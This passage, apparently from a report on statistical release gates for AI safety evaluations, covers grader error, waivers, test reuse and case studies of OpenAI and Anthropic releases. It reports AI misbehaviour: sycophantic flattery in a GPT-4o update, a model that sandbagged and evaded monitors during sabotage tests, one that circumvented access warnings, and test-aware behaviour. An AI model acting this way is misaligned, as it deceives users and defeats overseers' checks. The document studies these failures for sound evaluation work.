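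(V + W ÷ m) ÷ n

where V is how much the failure probability varies from prompt to prompt and W is the average variance of answers to the same prompt. Repetition shrinks only the second part. With an overall failure rate of 5%, V and W add up to 0.0475. If each accounts for half, ten answers to each of 400 prompts carry as much information as single answers to about 730 prompts. Treating them as 4,000 independent results would make the confidence bound far too narrow. Likewise, the 610 answers in Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests cover only 61 requests.

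Running each prompt several times also allows a stricter pass rule, under which a prompt fails if any of its answers is unsafe. This rule is sensible when a determined user can keep retrying. The chance of failing rises with the number of answers, and a prompt with a 5% chance of an unsafe answer on each try has a 40% chance of at least one unsafe answer in ten tries. The developer therefore has to fix the number of answers in advance, along with the floor.

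Ordinary confidence bounds also leave out the effects of prompt wording and the choice of grader (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). Adding prompts narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the error from a poor grader, so the true value becomes more likely to lie outside the interval.

### Errors by automated graders

The calculations so far assume that we know which responses were unsafe. In practice, a language model often makes that judgment, as the international AI evaluation network NAAIMES (2026) notes in its guidance on automated testing. Recent comparisons with human labels show that these graders can be badly wrong, either by missing unsafe responses or by flagging safe ones.

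A gate's pass rate can change when the developer switches graders, even if the candidate stays the same. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked four graders on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, while three small general-purpose language models caught 65%, 17% and 6%. In *SARSteer* (2025), the grader marked 43 safe responses as unsafe but only three unsafe ones as safe, out of 500. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models treat human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT raised more false alarms.

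Published error rates also need careful reading. The grader in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) missed about 13% of violations, but the paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, which it describes as missing one violation in ten. The reported rate divides the 26 missed violations by all 270 responses, including safe ones, instead of by the roughly 195 responses that the paper's other figures imply were violations.

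If q is the true failure rate, R the grader's recall on unsafe responses and F the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks unsafe, the measured failure rate will on average be

qR + (1 − q)F

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) gives realistic numbers. Its grader made 5,000 decisions, including 146 on cases that people had labelled harmful. It missed 76 of these and raised 233 false alarms, so R is 48% and F is 4.8%. With this grader, a model that never gave an unsafe response would score only 95.2%, and on 400 prompts it would demonstrate a 95% floor about one time in twenty. A grader that misses harmful responses but raises no false alarms is more dangerous. If its recall is 65%, a true failure rate of 7.5% is measured as 4.9%, which clears the 95% floor.

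Errors also varied by category. Violence accounted for 118 of the 233 false alarms, and sexual content for 34 of the 76 missed responses. The same floor would be too strict in one category and too lenient in the other. Of the 76 missed responses, 63 had an educational or explanatory framing, so a candidate trained to use that framing more often could improve its score without becoming safer.

Comparing two models with the same grader doesn't cancel the errors. If the grader treats both models alike, it shrinks the difference between them by a factor of R − F. With the rates above, a true loss of five points would look like 2.2, which makes it easier to pass a regression test and a non-inferiority test alike. If the grader treats the models differently, it can create a difference out of nothing. Arawjo simulated graders with such biases and found that high agreement with people offers surprisingly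 little protection. In one setting, a grader with a kappa of 0.81 still produced significant but false differences about 37% of the time. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 "almost perfect".)

Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. The grader scores every response, people label a random sample, and the developer adjusts the overall score by the average disagreement in the sample:

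corrected score = grader's score on all responses + (human score − grader's score) on the sample

Suppose the grader rates 96% of all responses safe. If it also rates 96% of the human-labelled sample safe, but people rate only 93% of that sample safe, the corrected score is 93%. The confidence bound must account for the size of both the human-labelled sample and the full test. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each condition, chosen at random and kept separate from any data used to tune the grader.

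Thirty labels are too few for a strict floor because they may not contain a single failure. Even with 100 human labels on a 400-prompt category, adding a grader whose verdicts have a squared correlation of 0.4 with human verdicts makes the estimate only about as precise as 143 human labels would.

Checking only the responses that the grader flagged takes less work, but it can only raise the score. Suppose the grader flags 14 of 400 responses and people confirm that 12 are unsafe, which leaves 388 apparently safe, just enough to pass. People then read a random 100 of the 386 unflagged responses and find nothing wrong. Up to nine unsafe responses could still be among the rest, which would bring the total to 21 failures and lower the score to 94.75%. People would have to read nearly all of the responses the grader approved to pass this category with confidence.

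## What happens when a release falls short

Suppose the running example's candidate meets nine of its ten floors but gives 28 unsafe responses to the 400 self-harm prompts, a score of 93%. A candidate with a true rate of 95% would score 93% or lower only about one time in twenty, so this candidate's true rate is probably below 95%. The developer can block the release, retrain the model, narrow the release, add a safeguard or waive the floor.

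A missed limit is enough to block the release. The gate can do this automatically, and nobody should have to prove that users would be harmed. If the team suspects a faulty grader, it can investigate while the release stays blocked. The drawback is that users keep the baseline, which may be worse than the candidate in other categories.

Retraining makes sense if the developer has found a likely cause of the failure in the training data or the rewards. The training team can make this decision itself, since the retrained model is a new candidate and has to pass the whole gate again. Rerunning only the self-harm test would not be enough, because a model trained to be more careful about self-harm may start refusing harmless questions about depression.

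To justify a narrower release, the developer has to show that the failures come from a use it can block. If 25 of the 28 failures came from the 100 prompts that included an image, the candidate scored 99% on the other 300, and the developer could ship it without image input. Because the team found that pattern by looking at the results, it should confirm the pattern on new prompts. Product managers can propose such a restriction, but someone outside the product team should check that users can't easily get around it.

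A new safeguard, such as a filter on the model's replies, has to bring the complete system within the original limits. The system can have at most 12 failures and still demonstrate the 95% floor, so the filter would have to catch at least 16 of the 28 failures, or 57%, while keeping wrongful refusals within the 0.5% ceiling. The filter's average recall is a poor guide to how many it will catch, because the failures that remain after safety training may be the ones that filters miss too. Whoever approves ordinary releases can approve this one after a full rerun of the gate with the safeguard on.

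A waiver ships a system that the developer knows has missed a limit, so it needs evidence that waiting would do more harm than releasing. The decision belongs with a senior person who is accountable for harm to users and has no stake in the launch date. Engineers settled the borderline cases in the gate that Maiorano describes, which may be fine for a marketing assistant but not for self-harm. A useful waiver records

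- the limit, the result and its margin of error;
- the expected harm and the reason for accepting it;
- any compensating safeguard, with the test results that support it;
- the name of the person who approved it;
- an expiry date, and the result in live use that would trigger a rollback.

### Limits fixed before the results

A floor chosen after the test can't block anything the developer already wants to release. If the candidate scores 93% and the company then sets the floor at 92%, nobody can tell what score would have stopped the release. If the company had put 95% in writing before the test, it would have to admit a miss, and a named person would have to approve the waiver. The 95% floor would also still apply to the next candidate.

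The choice of test needs the same protection. Suppose a team could justify using any of three graders and picks one after seeing the scores. A candidate exactly at the floor has a 5% chance of passing by luck with any one grader. If the graders' errors are independent, picking the best of three scores raises that chance to about 14% (1 − 0.95^3).

A limit set in advance can turn out to be wrong. GPT-5.5's low score on hate came from translation requests that OpenAI's policies permit, and a rigid floor could have blocked the model's release for fulfilling them. Granting a waiver is better than changing the limit, because it keeps both the original limit and the miss on record. Neither a waiver nor a changed limit helps with a harm that no limit covers.

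### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company had to withdraw within days, despite a long series of checks. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI recognised that this behaviour could endanger mental health.

At the time, OpenAI's review of a new model could include

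- offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness;
- hands-on testing by in-house experts, known informally as "vibe checks";
- safety evaluations, including how the model answered questions about suicide and health;
- tests for severe risks, such as help with bioweapons, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), both mainly for frontier models;
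- A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version.

OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as blocking, and those dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. It also measured hallucination and deception, but more to track progress than to stop a launch. The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

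The fault probably arose from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts and launched the new version.

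OpenAI's A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. The tests rely on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and people often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model could do well because it flattered users. Training had also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings in the tests provided little independent confirmation.

OpenAI could have investigated the testers' vague impression that something was slightly off. Testers probably feel that way about most new models, and a company that blocked every release for that reason would seldom ship anything. But a few hundred prompts in which users describe bad plans or false beliefs would have taken little time to write, and OpenAI could have used them to measure the suspected problem and compared the results with the A/B test.

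OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap to reduce the damage. To fix the problem, it began a full return to the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. This rule is better than the one it replaced, but it sets no threshold, so someone still has to decide how strong a tester's doubt must be to stop a release.

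### GPT-5.6 and the self-harm test

Fifteen months later OpenAI faced a similar choice, but this time the poor results came from a formal test. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the August 6, 2026 update, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI found Sol comparable to the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant in every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content. Luna was comparable in every category except gore.

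OpenAI added a system-level mitigation for sexual content to keep graphic erotic material from reaching users. For gore, the only extra restrictions it cited were for users it believes may be under 18. It runs these evaluations on the model without system-level safeguards, so the scores don't measure how well either protection works.

The more serious result came from simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In these tests, an artificial user talks to the model at length and adapts to its answers, and a grader checks every reply. Sol was largely comparable to its predecessor except on self-harm, where its performance fell. The drop was statistically significant, whereas OpenAI had dismissed most of GPT-5.5's drops as statistically insignificant.

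OpenAI shipped the model, explaining that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in online experiments. It said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why the offline and online results differed. In its discussion of the result, OpenAI does not mention a waiver or a limit that Sol missed.

There is a good case for accepting this evidence. An online experiment measures what happens to real users, while the simulated test's error rates don't describe ordinary use, because its users are adversarial and OpenAI built it to be difficult. This experiment also seems to have looked directly for harmful responses, unlike the GPT-4o experiment, which mostly measured what people liked. Holding Sol back would have denied users its improvements, too. It scored 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical uses, compared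 with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant, and it made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on three difficult sets of prompts, one of which covered high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions.

The main weakness is that an experiment can easily miss an increase in a rare harm. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the old model responds badly in 1% of those. A million conversations would then contain about ten bad responses. If the new model responded badly twice as often, it would produce about 20 in another million, and a standard significance test would miss the difference roughly half the time. "No observed increase" is the weaker of the two standards of proof described earlier, under which a small sample makes release more likely. To show that Sol was no worse, OpenAI would need to report how many self-harm conversations each model handled and the largest increase consistent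 with the data.

The offline test's design also makes its result harder to dismiss. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. If those models included GPT-5.5 Instant, the test was biased in Sol's favour, but Sol still did worse than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI also tested Sol at its lowest reasoning setting because most people use the model that way.

A modest regression on this test could also affect a larger share of conversations than of replies, because the score is the percentage of individual replies that comply with policy. If failures are independent, a drop from 99% to 98% compliance reduces the share of 20-reply conversations without a violation from 82% to 67%.

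On balance, the online evidence could have supported a gradual rollout with a preset trigger for rollback. It doesn't establish that Sol is as safe as its predecessor for people who talk about harming themselves. The gains on health questions don't establish this either, because separate floors exist so that benefits to one group of users can't offset harm to another. OpenAI could have learned more by rerunning the simulated conversations with its production safeguards on. A recovery would have explained why the two results disagreed, and a second regression would have been a strong reason to wait.

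### Claude Fable 5's system prompt

Anthropic had used a system prompt to deal with a similar problem two months earlier. In June 2026 it released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, is for a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic tested both in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm and measured the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

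| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with its system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (±13) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |

(The API is the service through which other companies build on the model. Mythos Preview's earlier score of 94% came from a different version of the test.)

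Anthropic calls Fable 5's results without a system prompt a regression from Mythos Preview. The 12-point gap between the two models is within the margin of error, so a regression test alone would not have flagged it. But Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and found Fable 5 slightly weaker overall. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker. Clinicians dispute these substitutes, and research has not shown that they reduce the urge. Fable 5 was also more likely to attach a diagnosis, such as depression, that the user had not mentioned. Like Mythos Preview, it sometimes endorsed self-harm as an effective way of coping or supported a user's wish to avoid professional help.

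Before the release, Anthropic changed the claude.ai system prompt to address all four behaviours. The changes made the substitutes and the diagnoses less frequent and partly corrected the support for avoiding help. They did less to reduce the endorsement of self-harm as a way of coping, and Anthropic says that fixing it in training is a consideration for future models. This endorsement is arguably the most dangerous of the four behaviours, and a score of 96% doesn't show that it is also the most likely to remain.

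This use of a compensating safeguard is well supported for claude.ai, because Anthropic tested the model with the prompt in place and the rise from 58% to 96% is far too large to be noise. Fable 5 also did better than Opus 4.8 on claude.ai. However, the prompt raised refusals of benign requests about suicide and self-harm from zero to 0.45% (±0.34), which would only just meet the running example's ceiling.

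A prompt used as a safeguard may help one model and harm another, so a developer has to test it with each model. In long conversations about child safety, the claude.ai prompt raised Fable 5's score from 88% to 96% but coincided with a fall in Sonnet 4.6's score from 92% to 85%.

For the API, by contrast, Anthropic encouraged developers to apply comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress, and developers can copy from the public claude.ai prompt. But without a suitable prompt, Fable 5 in a companionship app would behave appropriately in little more than half of these conversations. By the standard of the running example, releasing it on the API required a waiver, even though Opus 4.8 had done no better there.

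### Narrower releases and earlier gates

The division into Fable and Mythos is a narrowed release. Anthropic (2026) judged that the underlying model was below its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, though this was much less clear than for earlier models. It equipped Fable 5 with classifiers that detect high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 and the user gets a notice. The main developer API blocks the request by default and returns a reason.

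To launch sooner, Anthropic accepted more false positives from these classifiers so that they would miss fewer dangerous requests, and said it would improve their precision afterwards. This is easier to defend when the fallback is another capable model rather than a flat refusal, but a temporary ceiling should have an end date. For the catastrophic risks covered by Anthropic's scaling policy, specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision. Anthropic used the same two-part arrangement for the successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026.

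A gate before public release comes too late if the model can do damage inside the company that built it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, describes an alignment evaluation that the model must pass before internal use. Alignment here means roughly that the model stays within its authorized scope and respects security boundaries. OpenAI also isolated its development systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored all the model's activity, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting).

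Astra improved on most of the safety measures that OpenAI reported. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was harder to monitor. It was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks.

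OpenAI released Astra anyway and extended its monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools. But monitoring depends partly on the property that got worse, which weakens it as compensation. OpenAI points out that the failures occurred largely when it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall to break security rules. It also accepts that it needs ways to audit a model that don't rely on the chain of thought. A safeguard that fails under the same conditions as the model adds less protection than its test results suggest, so a developer should test the two together.

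### Change plans for medical devices

All of these companies decided for themselves what to do about a poor result. A US manufacturer of medical software has less freedom if it uses a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and the tests they must pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application for each.

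FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new submission. FDA's 2024 version explains the same three parts in detail.

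In the 2024 version, the part that most resembles a release gate is the modification protocol. For each planned change, it should state

- how the manufacturer will collect data and keep the test data away from the developers;
- which parts of the model it will retrain, and what will trigger the retraining;
- the study design, performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria;
- how it will release the update, inform users and monitor the results.

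Acceptance criteria are the limits the modified device must meet. FDA asks how the manufacturer will ensure that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, does not cause an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity. It also expects the manufacturer to compare the modified device with both the original and the latest version to guard against gradual decline.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples combines a floor with a target for false positives. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan requires the false-alarm rate to fall significantly and sensitivity to stay within a preset non-inferiority margin of the original device's. An update that meets both conditions can be released without a new application. If the manufacturer finds that the retrained software can also predict instability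 before it begins, it can't advertise this under the plan, because the plan contains no test for it.

If a modification misses its acceptance criteria, the protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and not making the change. The manufacturer may rerun the test only if a root-cause analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan itself, as would presumably be the case with a corrupted data file. This exception is sensible, but each rerun gives a substandard update another chance to pass by luck, so the manufacturer should document the cause before it sees a second result.

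A manufacturer that wants to release the update anyway will probably need a new marketing submission, which leaves the decision to FDA. A change in method will probably require one too. In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but can't use the reference standard named in its protocol, so it has to submit a new application even though the plan covered the update. Changing the acceptance criteria also generally requires FDA review. FDA's guidance is not legally binding in itself, but a device that departs from its authorized plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and FDA can seek to have it seized or its sale stopped.

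That is a much stronger commitment than a limit in a company's internal policy, which the company can change overnight. It works because the plans are narrow. FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify, and the modifications must keep the device within its intended use. The developer of a general-purpose assistant could write such a plan for a retrained safety classifier or a revised system prompt, but would struggle to write one for an entirely new model because it can't describe the model's abilities and faults in advance. The developer could still adopt two of the rules for every release, recording each missed limit and giving someone outside the product team the power to refuse a waiver or a change to the limits.

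The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will remain compliant as it changes. An update that performed worse than the provider had foreseen in the documentation would presumably lose the exemption and need a new assessment.

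## How a gate can be passed without a safer system

A gate with both floors and a ceiling blocks an assistant that refuses everything, but it can still pass one that is no safer than the previous version. The developer may have fitted the system to the test or changed the test until the system passed. A system may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does with users. Fresh test prompts help against fitting but do little about a system that can detect tests.

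### Reusing one set of prompts

Suppose the team behind the running example edits the system prompt every day, runs the gate on each edit, and keeps the edits that pass. The gate reports only "pass" or "fail", and nobody on the team sees a test prompt. Some edits pass because they make the assistant safer, and others because they happen to suit these 4,000 prompts. Each new edit builds on the ones that passed, so the assistant slowly adapts to the test set. As *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) points out, any signal from a hidden test set carries some information about it.

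Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a bad case. They began with the best possible prediction model, so that any change could only make it worse. A simulated developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 examples, each at a 10% significance level, and learned only whether each change was approved. In 75% of trials at least one inferior change got through. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. (AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.)

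This developer was trying to overfit a test of only 100 examples. Even without any adaptation, fifty tests at the 10% level would produce some errors. An honest team with a larger test should overfit much less, but it needs a way to work out how large the test must be.

### Label counts in ease.ml/ci

Continuous integration is the software practice of testing every change automatically when a programmer submits it. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) adapts it to machine learning with a tool that calculates how many labelled examples a reusable test set needs. The developer writes a condition with up to three variables:

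- n, the accuracy of the new model;
- o, the accuracy of the old model;
- d, the share of inputs on which their predictions differ.

The condition "n − o > 0.02 +/- 0.01" requires the new model's accuracy to exceed the old one's by more than two percentage points, with a tolerance, ε, of one point for error in measuring the difference. The reliability, 1 − δ, is the probability that the measurement error stays within that tolerance. The developer also chooses whether the tool accepts or rejects a model when the measured difference is within ε of the two-point threshold, and a safety gate should reject it.

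The simplest condition is an absolute floor, such as "n > 0.95 +/- 0.01". By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that accuracy measured on N random examples is more than ε above the true accuracy is at most e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

N = ln(1/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

With a tolerance of one point and a reliability of 0.9999, δ is 0.0001 and ln(1/δ) is 9.21, so N is 9.21 ÷ 0.0002, or about 46,000.

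If the developer wants to test 32 models and has finalized all of them before the first test, the Bonferroni correction limits each test to δ/32. The logarithm rises to 12.68 and N to about 63,000.

If the developer sees each result before building the next model, a correction for 32 tests is too small. The second model can depend on whether the first one passed, so there are two possible second models, four possible third models, and 2^32 − 1 possible models across all 32 tests. The developer will build only 32 of them, but nobody knows in advance which 32, so the guarantee has to cover all the possible models.

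| Use of the test set | Error allowed per test | Logarithm | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | δ | 9.21 | about 46,000 |
| 32 models fixed in advance | δ ÷ 32 | 12.68 | about 63,000 |
| 32 models, each chosen after the last result | δ ÷ 2^32 | 31.39 | about 157,000 |

These agree with the paper's figures, the last of which is 156,955. Covering four billion possible models takes only 3.4 times as many examples as covering one, because the number of examples depends on the logarithm of the error allowance.

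Limits on the new model's accuracy relative to the old model's require more labels. To measure the difference, n − o, within one percentage point, the tool measures each accuracy within half a point, which raises the totals for 32 tests to 267,385 labels with fixed models and 641,684 with adaptive ones. The paper describes 30,000 to 60,000 labels per 32 tests as reasonable for many users. If the old and new models disagree on at most 10% of inputs, a sharper inequality reduces the requirements to about 29,000 and 67,000 labels. Another way to reduce the number of labels is to replace the test set as soon as a result changes from fail to pass. Until then every result is a fail, so each test has only one possible history of earlier results, and the correction for fixed models is enough.

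The running example has far fewer prompts. With the exact binomial calculation in place of Hoeffding's inequality, and a 5% chance of error across all uses, the 400 self-harm prompts can demonstrate a 95% floor under these conditions:

| Use of the 400 prompts | Unsafe responses allowed |
|---|---|
| One candidate | 12 |
| 32 candidates fixed in advance | 7 |
| 32 candidates, each chosen after the last result | not even 0 is enough |

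In the adaptive case, the developer would need a perfect score on 491 prompts. Even that assumes the team learns only whether the category passed each run. Most teams also see the score and read the failures, which reveals far more, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

### Cheaper reuse

*A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) acknowledges that the calculation's main limitation is that it guards against a developer who deliberately overfits. This protection burdens ordinary developers, who may not need it. *Building Continuous Integration Services for Machine Learning* (Karlas, Interlandi and colleagues, 2020) made such tests work with existing development tools, and other researchers found ways to reduce the burden.

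In Feng and colleagues' methods, when a change passes, its share of the error allowance moves to later tests. The methods also account for how similar successive models are, since similar models tend to make the same errors. In a simulation of an honest developer who kept retraining on new data, with 800 test examples and up to 15 tests, an average of two changes passed under the standard correction and 5.5 under the best new method. The final model's AUC was 0.75 with the standard correction and 0.80 with the new method. The new method requires the developer to specify a series of updates in advance, much as FDA's change control plans do.

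*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method that takes into account that most candidates fail. If a gate has tested one candidate per round and approved three in 31 rounds, those approvals could have fallen in 4,495 different patterns, far fewer than the two billion possible sequences of 31 results. REUSE divides the error allowance among the patterns, and the developer learns only which candidate, if any, the gate approved.

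In the experiment, a language model acted as the developer. In each of 200 rounds, it proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and every round reused the same test set. The results below are for 30 runs with 2,000 test examples. A false promotion is an approved change that brought no improvement on separate data.

| Rule | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | True improvement | Overstatement by the reused test |
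|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Correct for the number of tests only | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

About a fifth of the changes approved because they scored best were useless or harmful, but the final systems were as good as those from REUSE. The correction for the number of tests also produced no false promotions, even though it ignores adaptation. So the experiment is strong evidence against keeping whatever scores best, but little evidence that adaptation itself did much harm. REUSE probably beat the simpler correction because it uses most of its error allowance early, when large improvements are still available. The experiment covered one classification task and no safety categories. Sun and colleagues also note that reused benchmarks often show less overfitting in practice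 than the worst-case theory predicts.

A developer without the resources for any of these guarantees can still keep some prompts out of the daily gate. *AgentDevel* (2026) gates each version of an AI agent on its development examples and saves a separate set for one final evaluation. A much lower score on the saved set is a sign that the agent has been fitted to the development examples. But if the team then fixes the failures found on the saved set, that set is no longer an independent test.

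Adding prompts over time also helps, though it is hard to tell how much. Maiorano enlarged the marketing assistant's test from 59 to 133 scenarios and found the required success rate harder to sustain. He takes this as evidence against overfitting. But harder new scenarios would lower the rate whether or not the system was overfitted, so a better check would compare results on old and new scenarios of similar difficulty.

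### Training on prompts like the test

A team that finds a weakness in how a model handles self-harm prompts may write a thousand similar prompts and train the model on them. This is a normal way to fix a fault, but the model may learn to recognise a style of prompt instead of the danger behind it. A test made of similar prompts can't show which it has learned. Researchers call a test contaminated when its items, or near copies of them, get into the training data.

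The easiest precaution is to check the training data for overlap with the evaluation data. *CLAP* (2026), a system for adapting language models to particular businesses, does this before training begins. This search can find copied wording, but it is likely to miss the same trick in different words.

Taking test prompts from a source that contributed nothing to training is a stronger remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts designed to trick the model into giving dangerous help with biology, violence or cybersecurity. The attacker models that wrote them include GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses in safety training. To test whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each test from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. Astra had high refusal rates, which OpenAI attributes to robustness training.

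The results from the unfamiliar source need their own limit. On a test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar attacks, a model that refuses all the familiar ones and 83% of the unfamiliar ones has an average refusal rate of 91.5%. OpenAI announced the same rate for Astra on its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those evaluations were also split evenly, Astra's refusal rate on the unfamiliar attacks could be anywhere from 83% to 100%.

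Any comparison with older models on the static test is also biased in Astra's favor, because OpenAI told the attackers to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it expected the earlier models' lower refusal rates. Using a held-out attacker fixes the contamination of the training data but not this bias in the choice of prompts.

Two attackers from the same company may also share habits. For conversations of several turns, OpenAI used attackers that it describes as quite different from those in training, and Astra again did better than earlier models. Attacks from outside the company are more independent still. On OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains hidden instructions for the model, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of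 the time. On 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, even with safeguards on. The two sets of attacks differ in difficulty as well as source, so the gap doesn't measure overfitting. It does show why a developer shouldn't rely only on attacks from its own training programme. (GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the Gray Swan set was 27.0%, so the improvement holds up on outside attacks.)

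A developer can also write the test after training has finished. OpenAI did this for a test of whether an agent respects warnings such as a denial of access, so Astra's training data could not have contained a copy of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the warnings in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also built a test of hacking skill from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months, out of concern that models might have seen older ones. Such tests soon need replacing, because the developer has to write new ones once it trains a later model on the failures or on data that describes the same vulnerabilities.

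### Changing the test

A developer can also change the test instead of the candidate. Each change in the table below can turn a fail into a pass, and each can be legitimate.

| Change | Legitimate when | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the categories | The policy changed, and the new boundaries predate the candidate's results | Dated definitions, with both models' scores under the old and new categories |
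| Use another baseline | The production version is no longer available, or the product has changed | Version and settings of both systems, with a reason dated before the test |
| Remove prompts | The prompts are faulty, whichever model fails them | The removed prompts, the reasons, and both models' scores with and without them |
| Repeat the run | A fault unrelated to the candidate spoiled the first run | Every run, including abandoned ones, with the cause recorded before the second result |
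| Relabel responses | Reviewers also check responses that the grader passed | The number of labels changed in each direction, for both models |

For example, merging self-harm with a much easier category could hide the 28 failures that blocked the earlier candidate, unless evaluators also report scores under the old categories.

A weak baseline can make a loss look like a gain. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about self-harm, Opus 4.8 behaved appropriately 61% of the time without a system prompt and 85% of the time with the claude.ai system prompt. A hypothetical successor that scored 75% with that prompt would be 14 points better than the first figure but 10 points worse than the model claude.ai users already had. The comparison is fair only if both models run with the settings that users will get.

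Removing prompts has a large effect when only a few failures separate a pass from a fail. Suppose a candidate fails on 23 of 400 prompts, and the team then discards 20 as ambiguous, including 12 of the 23 it failed. That leaves 11 failures in 380, which is few enough to pass. The discarded prompts may have been ambiguous, but the team was more likely to notice ambiguity in prompts that blocked its release. To avoid this, people who don't know the results should decide which prompts are faulty.

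Developers also retire tests for being too easy. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models scored close to the maximum on them. Dropping them makes sense for measuring progress, but a release gate should keep such tests if they take little compute to run, since a fall from 99.9% to 95% would still be worth knowing about. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that retrains small models as new failures turn up, has a partial safeguard, in that a candidate that passes the current test set must also be tested on the previous version. A failure on a prompt removed two versions ago could still go unnoticed.

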